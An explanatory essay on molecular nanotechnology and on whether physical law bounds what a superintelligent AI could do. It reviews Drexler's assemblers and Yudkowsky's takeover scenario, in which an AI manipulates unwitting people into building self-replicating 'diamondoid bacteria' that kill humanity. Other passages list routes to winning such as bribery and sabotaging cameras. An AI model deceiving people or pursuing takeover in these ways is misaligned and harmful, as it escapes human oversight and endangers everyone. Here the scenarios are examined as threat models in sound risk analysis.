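# Molecular nanotechnology and the limits physics sets on a superintelligence's options

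## Nanomachines in arguments about superintelligent AI

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed manufacture of objects by machines that place molecules with atomic precision. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out the idea in the 1980s and early 1990s, and nobody has yet built a machine of the kind he described. The idea has nevertheless become a stock example in debates about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms people at practically every mental task. One question in these debates is whether physics rules out any of the ways such an AI might try to defeat humanity. People who think nobody could contain the AI often answer that nobody can list its options, let alone rule them out (they call this cognitive uncontainability). When asked for a concrete option, they usually name self-replicating nanomachines.

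The example's great merit is that people can check it. Drexler argued from known physics that his machines would work, some chemists disputed this on the same basis, and a few laboratories have tried the first steps.

### Assemblers and self-replicators

Chemists normally make molecules by mixing. They bring the ingredients together at a suitable temperature and pressure, the molecules collide at random, and with luck most of them join in the right way. Drexler wanted to hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tiny arm and press it against the exact spot where it should bond. This is mechanosynthesis, and a molecular-scale device that builds things by it is an assembler. (Drexler later came to prefer the nanofactory, a fixed system of such devices that works more like a plant than like a roaming robot.)

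*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* compares ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of toy bricks hard, and mechanosynthesis to putting each brick exactly where you want it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote it for the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Around 2013, someone with a day job in materials science had made the opposite point in *For FAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, by comparing building molecular nanotechnology to shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. Both comparisons can be fair, because an assembler might place each piece precisely, but the first assembler would have to be built without one.

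A single assembler would also be far too slow to manufacture material in bulk. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an assembler that placed a million atoms per second would need roughly 1.6 billion years to make one gram of diamond.

The way round this is to have the machines build more machines. A self-replicator is a system that makes working copies of itself from the materials and energy around it, and its doubling time is how long a population of them takes to double. A cube one micrometre on a side, about the size of a bacterium and as dense as diamond, weighs about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. Starting from one such machine, 58 doublings would produce 2⁵⁸ machines, which together weigh about a tonne. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute a doubling time of one hour to Drexler's designs. At that rate, growing from one machine to a tonne would take 58 hours, provided the raw material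 and energy lasted.

Together, the two allow production without human industry. An ordinary factory needs mines, power stations, suppliers and staff, and an AI that got rid of people would lose all of them. Early enthusiasts valued this independence because it would save money. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter from a popular book on nanotechnology, promises compact plants that need little labour and can be built on cheap, remote land. An AI with hostile aims would care more about not needing people than about the savings.

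Some machinery of this general kind already exists. Algae are micrometre-sized, run on sunlight, and copy themselves in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions. Physics therefore permits tiny self-replicators. Drexler's proposal adds rigid parts, stronger materials, and control over where each piece goes, and the dispute is over whether these additions are possible.

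### From Feynman's lecture to grey goo

Histories of the idea usually begin with "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, which Drexler (2006) reprinted alongside his own work in *Engines of Creation 2.0*. Feynman saw nothing in the principles of physics against moving matter around atom by atom. He calculated that at 100 atoms per bit, all the books in the world would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew this was a safe estimate because DNA uses about fifty atoms per bit.

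Yudkowsky and Soares treat Feynman's lecture as a model of how to forecast technology. It is a good model, but their figures also show that something physics allows can take a long time to build. They write that a modern two-terabyte memory card holds 1/57 of Feynman's bits in a storage element 0.6 millimetres on a side. If that element is a cube, the card stores bits about 6,000 times less densely than Feynman's speck of dust would, more than sixty years after the lecture.

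Drexler's first paper on the subject, published in 1981, outlined protein engineering as the path to more general molecular machines, as a participant recalls in *The Hard Limits of Hard Nanotech*, another LessWrong discussion. His popular book *Engines of Creation* followed in 1986. The introduction to *Drexler Smalley Debate*, a 2003 exchange between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley, mentions some of the book's promises: assemblers that could build anything without pollution, something approaching immortality, and the colonisation of the solar system. Drexler also wrote a chapter on what could go wrong, which named "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" together as basic threats to life on Earth. Nanotechnology has therefore been paired with dangerous AI since the idea was first popularised. The book also introduced the phrase "grey goo", for replicators that escape control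 and turn the living world into copies of themselves.

The word "nanotechnology" soon caused confusion. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) described three uses of it. At Cornell it meant techniques for making chips at ever smaller scales, to a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology it meant synthetic organic chemistry, and to Drexler it meant self-replicating microscopic robots controlled by tiny mechanical computers. There has been huge progress in the first two senses, but we can infer rather little about the third from it.

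Drexler made his technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992). His method, which he calls exploratory engineering, uses known physical law to argue that a device is possible before anyone can build it, and favours designs that are easy to analyse over those that would perform best. The computers in the book work by sliding diamond rods because rods were easier to analyse than electronics. *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* describes the assembler as a descendant of the self-replicating machines that the mathematician John von Neumann had modelled, and passes on a doubt from Tim May about this approach. May observed that counting molecules and arm movements is much easier than designing a machine that works correctly through every one of perhaps trillions of physical states between the raw material and the finished gears.

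The grey goo fear reached its widest audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy worried that the products of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology might copy themselves, and he proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. In the same month, Freitas (2000) treated the fear as an engineering problem in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. The limits he identified on such replicators included energy, scarce chemical elements, waste heat and the speed at which the machines could disperse.

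### A floor under what an AI could do

Yudkowsky made nanotechnology central to the argument about AI. According to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), he once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The error in his prediction does not refute the physics, but it suggests treating what is possible as a separate question from how soon it could happen.

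In a 2008 chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considered how an AI running on a computer could act on the physical world. He argued that an AI that thinks much faster than people would find human helpers and factories very slow, so it would look for tools that work at something like its own speed. His main candidate was molecular machines, and he sketched a way to build them starting from biological machinery.

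The best-known version comes from *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this scenario, an AI with an internet connection gets unwitting people to make a crude molecular device. That device builds better ones, and the last generation consists of "diamondoid bacteria", which live on sunlight and air, spread around the planet and kill everyone at the same moment. Drexler uses "diamondoid" for stiff, densely bonded materials resembling diamond. "Bacteria" is best read as a figure of speech.

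Yudkowsky calls nanotechnology "the concrete example I usually use" and describes this scenario as his "lower-bound model". He claims that an AI could do at least this well, which would already be enough to win, but he does not forecast that it would use this method. A smarter AI would presumably find something better.

The lower bound holds only if physics permits the machine and the AI can get from nothing to a first working copy before anyone stops it. Drexler's calculations bear only on the first condition. In Yudkowsky's phrase "physically attainable lower bounds", the word "attainable" obscures the difference between a device that could exist and one that someone could actually make.

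In the list, Yudkowsky also uses "smart enough to build a nanosystem" as one marker of an AI too dangerous to get wrong. In his example of a drastic rescue, an AI under human control uses nanomachines to destroy the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, so that nobody can build a hostile one. He adds that he does not actually advocate this. He also argues that developers cannot teach a system to build nanotechnology by running a million failed attempts, because that would cost too much, so the system would have to carry over skills from other work. Its good behaviour would have to carry over as well, and Yudkowsky doubts that it would.

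### Nanotechnology in the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, a thesis quoted in Lawfare. Exotic nanotechnology, an old interest of theirs, still appears in the book but plays a smaller part. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review, Collier found "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond" in the fictional takeover story that fills chapters seven to nine, and called the phrase a Yudkowsky classic. A supplement page by Yudkowsky and Soares, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, confirms that these machines are molecular nanotechnology. The machines appear in Chapter 9, where the fictional AI has pushed its technology to the limits of physical possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares call the chapter their best guess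 at what those limits allow.

The takeover itself does not depend on nanomachines. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they deliberately chose a story in which the AI has no general ability to manufacture with atomic precision, and that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to their book's argument, since they think humanity would lose anyway. In 2022 Yudkowsky had written that the lower bounds from nanotechnology were "sufficient to carry the point". Three years later he and Soares no longer rely on those bounds. Refuting Drexler would therefore not refute the book, but its argument now depends on other routes to an AI victory, which need arguments of their own.

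They are no less confident about nanotechnology than before. They argue in the supplement that biology shows only the minimum of what is possible. Evolution is a poor designer because it is slow and because every step has to be advantageous. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. For a 3 per cent advantage and 100,000 organisms, that is 768 generations, and about 94 times in 100 the mutation dies out first. Evolution also relies on weak bonds. A carbon–carbon bond in diamond has a strength of about half an attojoule (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), while the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker. Engineers can skip the intermediate steps and choose the stronger bonds.

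Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how much room there might be to improve on biology with a design for an artificial red blood cell that Freitas published in 1998. The cell is a diamond or corundum shell one micrometre across that stores gas at 1,000 atmospheres, although Freitas calculated that it could withstand 100,000. He also calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural red cell of the same volume. Nobody can build one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might not work. They argue that some design probably would, since one success is enough even after a thousand failures.

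People had argued over the same inference in the replies to *For FAI*. One commenter took biology as a guide to what is feasible, noting that it uses a few dozen standard building blocks, makes errors at every step, needs constant repair and does nearly everything in water. Another repeated a physics professor's remark that grey goo already exists and is called bacteria, which have not torn the Earth apart. A third pointed to jets, whose performance nobody would have guessed from birds. Jets show that living things need not mark the limit, but not how far beyond them a molecular machine could go. As the first commenter answered, jets also rely on concentrated fuel and a large industry, and they do not reproduce.

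Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two claims that "attainable" had combined. They write that physics permitting such machines does not mean an early superintelligence could build them. They guess that it could, because the work seems to them "mostly like a cognitive challenge", with a testing phase that need not take long. Much depends on whether they are right, which *Nanosystems* cannot settle.

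### One example among many

*For FAI* accepts that AI is dangerous but argues that bringing in nanotechnology weakens the case. A story in which an AI arises and also invents nanomachines cannot be more probable than one in which an AI simply arises, yet the added detail makes the story feel more plausible, and it puts off physicists. According to *For FAI*, an AI could win by manipulating people and institutions, without any new physics or chemistry.

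A commenter agreed that the detail was unnecessary but replied to the probability point that nanotechnology is only one of a dozen such technologies, and that the chance of at least one working is high. This argument depends on how independent the technologies are. If an AI had ten independent routes to victory, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. But if all ten routes needed the same thing, say a long run of physical experiments that nobody noticed, and the AI had only an even chance of managing that, its overall chance could not exceed 50 per cent, however many such routes it had.

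Nanotechnology could fail for different reasons, and the reason matters. A flaw specific to diamond-like machines would remove one option and leave the others. An obstacle shared by every ambitious physical project would count against many options at once, including some that nobody has thought of. The first question is whether such machines could work and whether an AI could get from today's laboratories to the first one. The second is whether a negative answer would show that a superintelligence's options are limited, or only that critics and proponents had spent forty years arguing over the wrong example.

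## What it means to say that an agent's options cannot be bounded

Yudkowsky (2015) gives a fairly precise form to the claim that nobody can list a superintelligence's options. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page on the wiki Arbital, he calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds and cannot predict sharply what it can and cannot do. The property depends on the observer and on where the agent acts. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, because he cannot imagine everything it might play. He can easily contain it in the wider world, because he knows that it will not upset the board.

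Even a superintelligence can be contained in tic-tac-toe. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and anyone who learns the basic strategies can draw against any opponent. Yudkowsky adds that the agent must have no moves outside the game for this to hold. An agent that could use its own transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent would have been playing in the real world from the start.

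Researchers once used an evolutionary search (a program that improves designs by random variation and selection) to design a circuit that would generate a steady oscillation. The search instead wired the transistors into a radio that picked up an oscillation from nearby equipment. It was far less intelligent than the people who ran it, but it tried designs they would not have tried, so an agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than us.

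Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it knows facts we lack and can use them to form strategies that we would not recognise as workable even if we saw the plan. His example is a person in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. That person would understand bringing in cold river water, but would not see from a drawing why an air conditioner would work, because they don't know how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure or how electricity can drive a compressor.

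The remaining term, "domain", means the place where the agent acts. A domain is rich, relative to us, if it is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and if its known rules do not let us easily set absolute limits on what can happen there. Yudkowsky sketches a scale of increasing richness: tic-tac-toe as pure logic, chess, go, tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole. Physical tic-tac-toe ranks above go because the players have bodies and bank accounts. His model case is his story *That Alien Message*, in which a civilisation decodes a message hidden in the brightness of the stars, works out the physics of the beings who sent it, and escapes from the simulation it lived in.

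### Unpredictable moves and fixed rules

Being unable to predict what an agent will do does not mean that it can do anything. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the problem of prediction when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected the story, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, to explain the difficulty. If you could predict each of Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as it does. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict its moves exactly.

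That person can still often predict who will win. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you should conclude that it found something you missed and that your position is worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is good news for you. As Arbital points out, we can therefore still reason about minds better than our own, since we can often be surer of the outcome than of the moves that lead to it.

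The rules of chess allow another kind of prediction. A bishop that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one, and nobody will ever give checkmate on the first move. A novice can prove both without knowing anything about how his opponent thinks. Chess is too large for us to search, but it still has absolute limits that hold even for a perfect player. The important questions for containing an AI are whether the real world has limits of this sort and whether they rule out anything a defender cares about.

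### The argument in four steps

Yudkowsky spreads his argument over several short pages. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. A smarter agent searches options that we cannot list.
2. The known rules of the real world give no easy absolute limits on what such an agent can achieve.
3. Some of its winning options would look unworkable to us, even if we saw them.
4. We therefore cannot treat the chance that it has a decisive option missing from our list as negligible.

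Our failure to think of a decisive option is poor evidence that none exists, though this does not show that one does. Yudkowsky quantifies part of this claim by proposing that we give almost every superintelligence at least a one-third probability of being cognitively uncontainable. His exception is a system whose options are no more complicated than those of an oracle that reports whether statements are provable from the standard axioms of set theory.

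He does not derive the one third, and it is the probability that we cannot contain the agent in our minds, not the probability that the agent wins. The chance of a decisive surprise is that one third multiplied by the chance that an uncontainable agent has a decisive option we missed. If the second chance were one in ten, the product would be about 3 per cent, which is small but hardly negligible when everyone's life is at stake. The definition does not help us estimate the second chance. Lawfare's review of the 2025 book likewise lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

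In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes the much bolder claim that a sufficiently powerful mind with any medium-bandwidth channel to the world "will not find it difficult" to reach overpowering capabilities without human infrastructure. Ignorance cannot support a positive prediction like this, which needs at least one option that we have good reason to think would work. Yudkowsky offers nanotechnology as that option.

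The support for the third step is mostly historical. People of the tenth century could not have contained people of the twentieth, although their brains were much the same. Yudkowsky argues that for most practical problems, the best modern solution is one that a tenth-century observer could not have checked in advance. This is hard to dispute, but the twentieth century owed its advantage to a thousand years of experiment and accumulated industry. The comparison therefore shows how much extra knowledge is worth, but is little evidence of how fast a brilliant mind could acquire it.

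People have sometimes reasoned correctly about a technology decades before anyone could build it. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* says that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess most of the next century's inventions, but would not have been totally helpless.

### Lead, pinball and the empty sky

Physics can test the second step, which is about limits. *Resources for Chapter 6*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists "Even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics" among the objections that the book answers. Roberts, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly complains that extreme AI scenarios dwell on what is logically rather than physically possible. Both points are fair, but they are of little use until somebody names a law and shows which plans it excludes.

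Yudkowsky gives a counterexample to his own position. No agent, however smart, can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so the conversion requires removing three. Removing the first proton alone takes about 8 million electronvolts (eV), where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around a nucleus, and their energies are too small to remove a proton by a factor of about two million.

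Chemistry cannot turn lead into gold. This limit is absolute and easy to prove, but it applies only to one method. Particle accelerators have made minute amounts of gold by knocking protons out of lead nuclei, and an agent that only wants gold can buy it. There are likewise many ways to win a real game of chess. Yudkowsky lists bribing or drugging the opponent, switching the pieces while he is not looking, and sabotaging the cameras. A defender can often prove that one method will fail, but he usually wants to prevent an outcome, such as losing control of the planet, and for that he would have to close off every route to it.

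Some limits apply to thinking itself. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky accepts that a bit of evidence an agent could not already predict can eliminate at most half the probability it has spread over its hypotheses. He calls such limits very high, and the arithmetic supports him, since thirty bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion equally likely ones. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found a tighter limit in a game of pinball. An error in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom has become as large as the disks. Nobody can measure the starting position more precisely than that, so no intelligence can predict the thirteenth bounce.

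*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the 2025 book in the magazine Reason, extends the pinball result to markets and societies, and argues that such complex systems put fundamental limits on even a superintelligence. The pinball result is solid, but the extension is much weaker, because controlling a system doesn't require predicting it far ahead. Good pinball players keep a ball in play for minutes without foreseeing a dozen bounces, because they can hit it again. In the same way, an agent that watches and corrects can steer a system it cannot forecast. Its inability to forecast would be a serious problem only if its plan had to run for a long time with no chance to intervene, and the review does not show that a takeover would require such a plan.

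Yudkowsky also raises the Fermi paradox against his own argument: the universe is old and enormous, yet we see no sign of other civilisations. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, civilisations from much further away could have reached us, and their absence would be even harder to explain. That absence is therefore some evidence against such powers, though he calls it weak and it is probably weaker than it looks.

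Suppose there is a chance *a* that no other civilisation exists, and that if the new power exists, any other civilisation would find it, use it, and be visible to us. An empty sky then has probability *a* if the power exists. If other civilisations would stay invisible without the power, an empty sky is certain if the power does not exist. Seeing an empty sky therefore multiplies the odds that the power exists by *a*. This would be strong evidence against the power if *a* were 0.1, but would barely change the odds if *a* were 0.9.

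However, it is doubtful that other civilisations would stay invisible without new physics. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes a study by Armstrong and Sandberg, who worked through the physics of a published design for self-replicating space probes and a procedure for dismantling planets. They argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. If known physics is enough for that, other civilisations should be visible with or without new physics, and the empty sky mainly suggests that there are few of them. In any case, the empty sky is almost no evidence about machines that could overrun one planet, because we could not see that from another galaxy.

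### Whether we know all the laws that matter

Lead and gold are an easy case because the laws involved are so well tested. Yudkowsky asks what makes us think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. The physicist Sean Carroll gave an answer, at least for ordinary matter, in a blog post, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), and set it out in full in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021).

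Carroll's claim is about the Core Theory, a name he takes from the physicist Frank Wilczek. It consists of the Standard Model of particle physics together with Einstein's theory of gravity wherever gravity is weak. Carroll expects new particles to be found and thinks the deepest theory may look quite different, but he claims that none of this will change the rules for the atoms in people, planets or machines. For those rules to be wrong, we would have to be mistaken about how the known particles and forces behave, or be missing others that matter.

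On the first possibility, Carroll contrasts modern theory with Newton's law of gravity. Newton's law fails when gravity is strong, but nothing in the law itself warned anyone of that. It might as well have failed for very weak gravity, or for fast objects. A quantum field theory states where it should hold. Physicists write it with a cutoff energy Λ, and fold the effects of everything above the cutoff into the terms that describe events below it. For a simple field φ, measured in units of energy, the potential energy has the form

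V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + c₅φ⁵/Λ + c₆φ⁶/Λ² + …

where m is the field's mass and the c's are plain numbers, which physicists expect to be somewhere near one. All the later terms have Λ underneath, so they fade at energies far below the cutoff. Colliders have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ eV per particle. For a carbon–carbon bond the ratio of energies is 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹, and a correction that shrinks with the square of that ratio comes to about one part in 10²¹. Even nuclear fusion, at 1.8 × 10⁷ eV, lies well inside the tested range.

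Carroll relies on crossing symmetry to address missing particles. If an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle can annihilate and produce it. Physicists used the Large Electron–Positron Collider to measure how fast the Z boson decays, which shows how many kinds of light, barely interacting particle it can decay into. They found 2.9840 ± 0.0082, which the three known neutrinos account for. Any further light particle must interact even more feebly than neutrinos, and only about one of the roughly 10²¹ neutrinos that pass through a person in a lifetime hits anything.

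An unknown force could still be too weak to notice between single particles yet add up in bulk, as gravity does. Experiments leave some room for such a force at short range. But at the scale of an atom, any new force must have less than a millionth of the strength of electromagnetism. For a 3.6 eV bond, that limit is very roughly four millionths of an electronvolt. This is thousands of times less than the random thermal energy of an atom at room temperature, so the force could hardly help or hinder a molecular machine.

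*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, objects that leading minds in most ages, including the ancient Greeks and Newton's successors, would have made the same boast. Carroll had already offered a test in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood*, where he says anyone can refute him by pointing to one everyday phenomenon that conflicts with the known laws. This would have been easy in 1900, when nobody could explain why the Sun shines or why tables are solid, but it is not easy now. Carroll's reply seems right, and together with the point about cutoffs it makes "physicists have been wrong before" a much weaker argument than it sounds.

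Carroll lists several gaps in the argument. It assumes quantum mechanics, relativity and locality, which here means that the force from an object is the sum of the forces from its parts. Without locality, a force might appear only when particles are in some special arrangement, such as a brain. Carroll knows of no careful investigation of this and sees little reason to make one. Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, similarly argues that we have virtually no direct evidence that the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. An AI that assembled matter in entirely new patterns could in principle come across an exception to the theory. There is no positive evidence for one, though, and a defender who worried about it would have to worry equally about every other possibility that lacks evidence.

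Carroll also argues that the last discovery in fundamental physics to be put to practical use was arguably the pion, in 1947. The particles still to be found either take enormous accelerators to produce and vanish almost at once, or interact too weakly to manipulate. If he is right, a superintelligence will work with the same electrons, nuclei and forces as everybody else.

### Knowing the rules without knowing the game

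This closes off one source of strong uncontainability, new fundamental law, but leaves open a larger one, the unknown consequences of the laws we already have. Carroll makes this point in the 2010 follow-up, where he distinguishes knowing the rules of chess from being a grandmaster. He lists high-temperature superconductivity, consciousness and a cure for cancer among the things we do not understand despite having the rules. In *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), Wilczek writes that the Core Theory completes the analysis of matter for practical purposes, and that experiments have tested it under far more extreme conditions than chemistry or engineering requires. He also notes, in *Future Summary* (2001), that physicists can deduce quantitative consequences directly from the fundamental laws only in special, simple cases.

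Superconductors show that a modern expert can be in the position of the man with the drawing of the air conditioner. In 1985 physicists had all the laws that govern electrons in solids. If someone had handed them the recipe for a brittle ceramic of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, few would have predicted that it loses all electrical resistance at 93 degrees above absolute zero, as experimenters found in 1987. This behavior followed from the laws physicists already had, but nobody could calculate it.

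There could be a great many such facts. If each site in a block of only 1,000 atomic sites, ten along each edge, holds a hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen or oxygen atom, there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², possible arrangements. Nearly all of them would fall apart, but nobody could check even a tiny fraction to find the ones that would not.

Known laws also help the agent. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI could not design nanomachines that work at the first attempt, because it would not have thoroughly studied parts like those engineers use to build electronics. It then considers the reply that, since all the required laws are known, the AI could simulate everything and skip the experiments. Complete knowledge of the laws thus reassures a defender by ruling out surprises in the rules, but it also gives an attacker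 reliable equations. How useful those equations would be to the attacker depends on whether anyone can solve them for a large enough system, accurately enough, in the time available.

### Four grades of "impossible"

When people say an AI could not do something, they may mean any of four things, and the differences matter a lot to someone defending against that AI.

1. *Forbidden by law.* A well-tested law excludes the outcome for every design of the kind in question, as with making gold from lead by chemistry. Only new physics could change this.
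2. *Excluded by materials.* The laws alone would allow it, but no available substance has the necessary properties. A hanging steel cable of uniform thickness snaps under its own weight at a length of about 26 kilometres, if the steel can bear two gigapascals. A better material could change this, and so could a better design.
3. *No known route.* Nothing we know of excludes the finished object, but nobody knows how to get from here to there. Feynman's dust-speck library was in this position in 1959.
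4. *Expert verdict.* People who know the field judge it impossible without giving a derivation that others can check.

Physical limits belong under the first heading. A physical limit is a statement, derived from well-tested law, that no agent can do better than some amount. Such limits have special value in the argument about uncontainability because they can cover options that nobody has listed, whereas an objection to one design, however good, does not rule out the others. For example, we don't need to see a machine to know that it cannot put out more energy than it takes in.

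It is easy to misjudge which limits come from physical law and which come from materials. The steel cable can exceed its apparent maximum length if it is made thicker towards the top. In uniform gravity, a tapered cable can be any length, provided that its cross-sectional area grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 26 kilometres. At 260 kilometres, the top must have about 22,000 times the area of the bottom. Tapering therefore makes a length that seemed impossible merely very expensive with the same steel, and the expense might or might not stop someone.

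Expert verdicts can fail in a related way when the expert assumes a particular method without saying so. According to *AGI Ruin*, critics used to ask how Yudkowsky knew that even a superintelligence could work out the shapes proteins fold into without already having planet-sized supercomputers. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted many of these shapes on ordinary hardware, by learning from known proteins instead of simulating the folding atom by atom. The critics' doubt may have been reasonable for brute-force simulation, but it did not apply to other methods.

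An expert's verdict that something will fail is evidence to be weighed along with the rest. Experts often know that a scheme will fail long before they can prove it, and most schemes they dismiss do fail. But their verdict does not limit what an agent that knows more than they do can achieve. Our not knowing a way to do something is even less reassuring when the agent's main advantage over us is that it is better at finding ways.

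### Why nanomachines make a good test

Nanotechnology fits this scheme unusually well. The physical laws that govern it are not in doubt, because making and breaking bonds involves a few electronvolts per atom, about ten orders of magnitude below the energies at which colliders have tested the Core Theory. The count of arrangements above suggests a vast design space, in which the agent could easily find something we missed. Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize, declared the field's central device impossible.

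Few other options in the debate have all of these features. Nobody knows the laws of mass persuasion, so people arguing about whether an AI could gain power by persuading people soon end up relying on intuition. In the debate over molecular machines, each side claims that known physics supports it, so at least one side must be wrong about something specific. Drexler also published designs with dimensions, forces and error rates that critics can recalculate.

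## Drexler's proposal for building with positioned molecules

Drexler worked on the proposal for more than a decade before he published it in full. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) described machinery that would position reactive groups of atoms with atomic precision. He developed the idea in his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991), which he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky. *Nanosystems*, based on the thesis, came out the following year.

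The machines in the book would guide chemical reactions between molecules. In an open letter to Smalley, Drexler complained that critics kept picturing tiny fingers that pick up loose atoms one at a time, which he had never proposed. (Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections are about fingers of that kind.)

### One cycle of the arm

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote a popular description in which Drexler compares each tool to a single-shot stapler. The arm that holds it goes through the same cycle over and over:

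1. The arm receives a tool, which is a small handle with a reactive fragment of a few atoms bonded to its end.
2. It carries the fragment to one spot on the workpiece and holds it there.
3. The fragment bonds to the workpiece.
4. The arm pulls back, and the bond between the fragment and the handle breaks.
5. The spent tool travels back down through the arm, a loaded one takes its place, and other machinery recharges the spent one.

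Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, printed a diagram of Drexler's that shows how steps 2 to 4 might deposit carbon. A double bond attaches a carbon atom to the tool, and the atom has two electrons free to form new bonds (chemists call such a group a carbene). The arm lowers it onto a pair of carbon atoms in the workpiece that share a strained double bond. The reaction has no energy barrier, so the atoms bond as soon as they are close enough. Half of the carbon's double bond to the tool, the pi bond, holds only while its two ends stay aligned, so the arm breaks it by twisting the tool 90 degrees. Pulling the tool straight away then breaks the other half, the sigma bond, and leaves the carbon on the workpiece.

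That last pull has to break the right bond. If two bonds compete to break and one needs ΔE more energy than the other, the stronger bond breaks first with a probability of roughly exp(−ΔE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The product kT is the typical energy of thermal motion, about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. To keep this mistake below one in a trillion, ΔE must be at least 28 kT, or 0.7 eV, which is a fifth of the strength of a carbon–carbon bond. Many pairs of bonds differ by more than that, but a factory would need a suitable pair for every kind of step in every part, and Smalley doubted that many reactions would qualify.

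### Reactions in a flask and in a machine

If a molecule in a flask has ten similar sites, random collisions will make the reaction happen at all of them unless the chemist can make one site behave differently. In Drexler's alternative, which he calls machine-phase chemistry, a mechanical arm selects a site by moving to it, so the sites can be chemically identical, as he explains in Baum's article. This also prevents most side reactions, because the molecules that would take part in them never meet. Groups of atoms mounted beside the reacting ones could serve some of the functions of solvents and catalysts.

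But each arm makes only one bond at a time, and its mistakes stay in the product. If each step in a chemical synthesis succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a chemist still gets 37 per cent of the possible product after a hundred steps, and can usually separate it from the failures. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the manipulator arm Drexler designed contains about 4 million atoms. If each atom took one step, and each step succeeded 99.9999 per cent of the time, only about one arm in 55 would be free of errors. Drexler therefore needs error rates far lower than chemists normally care about, and heat is the obvious obstacle to achieving them.

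### How much the arm shakes

Everything warm vibrates, including the tip of the arm. The tip behaves much like a weight on a spring: moving it a distance x from its resting place takes an energy of ½kₛx², where kₛ is the stiffness. Thermal motion supplies ½kT on average in each direction. Setting the two equal gives the typical displacement σ:

σ = √(kT/kₛ)

If the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre (N/m), a sideways push of one nanonewton moves the tip by 0.1 nanometres (nm). At room temperature, σ is then about 0.02 nm. A carbon–carbon bond is 0.154 nm long, so the tip typically strays by about an eighth of a bond length.

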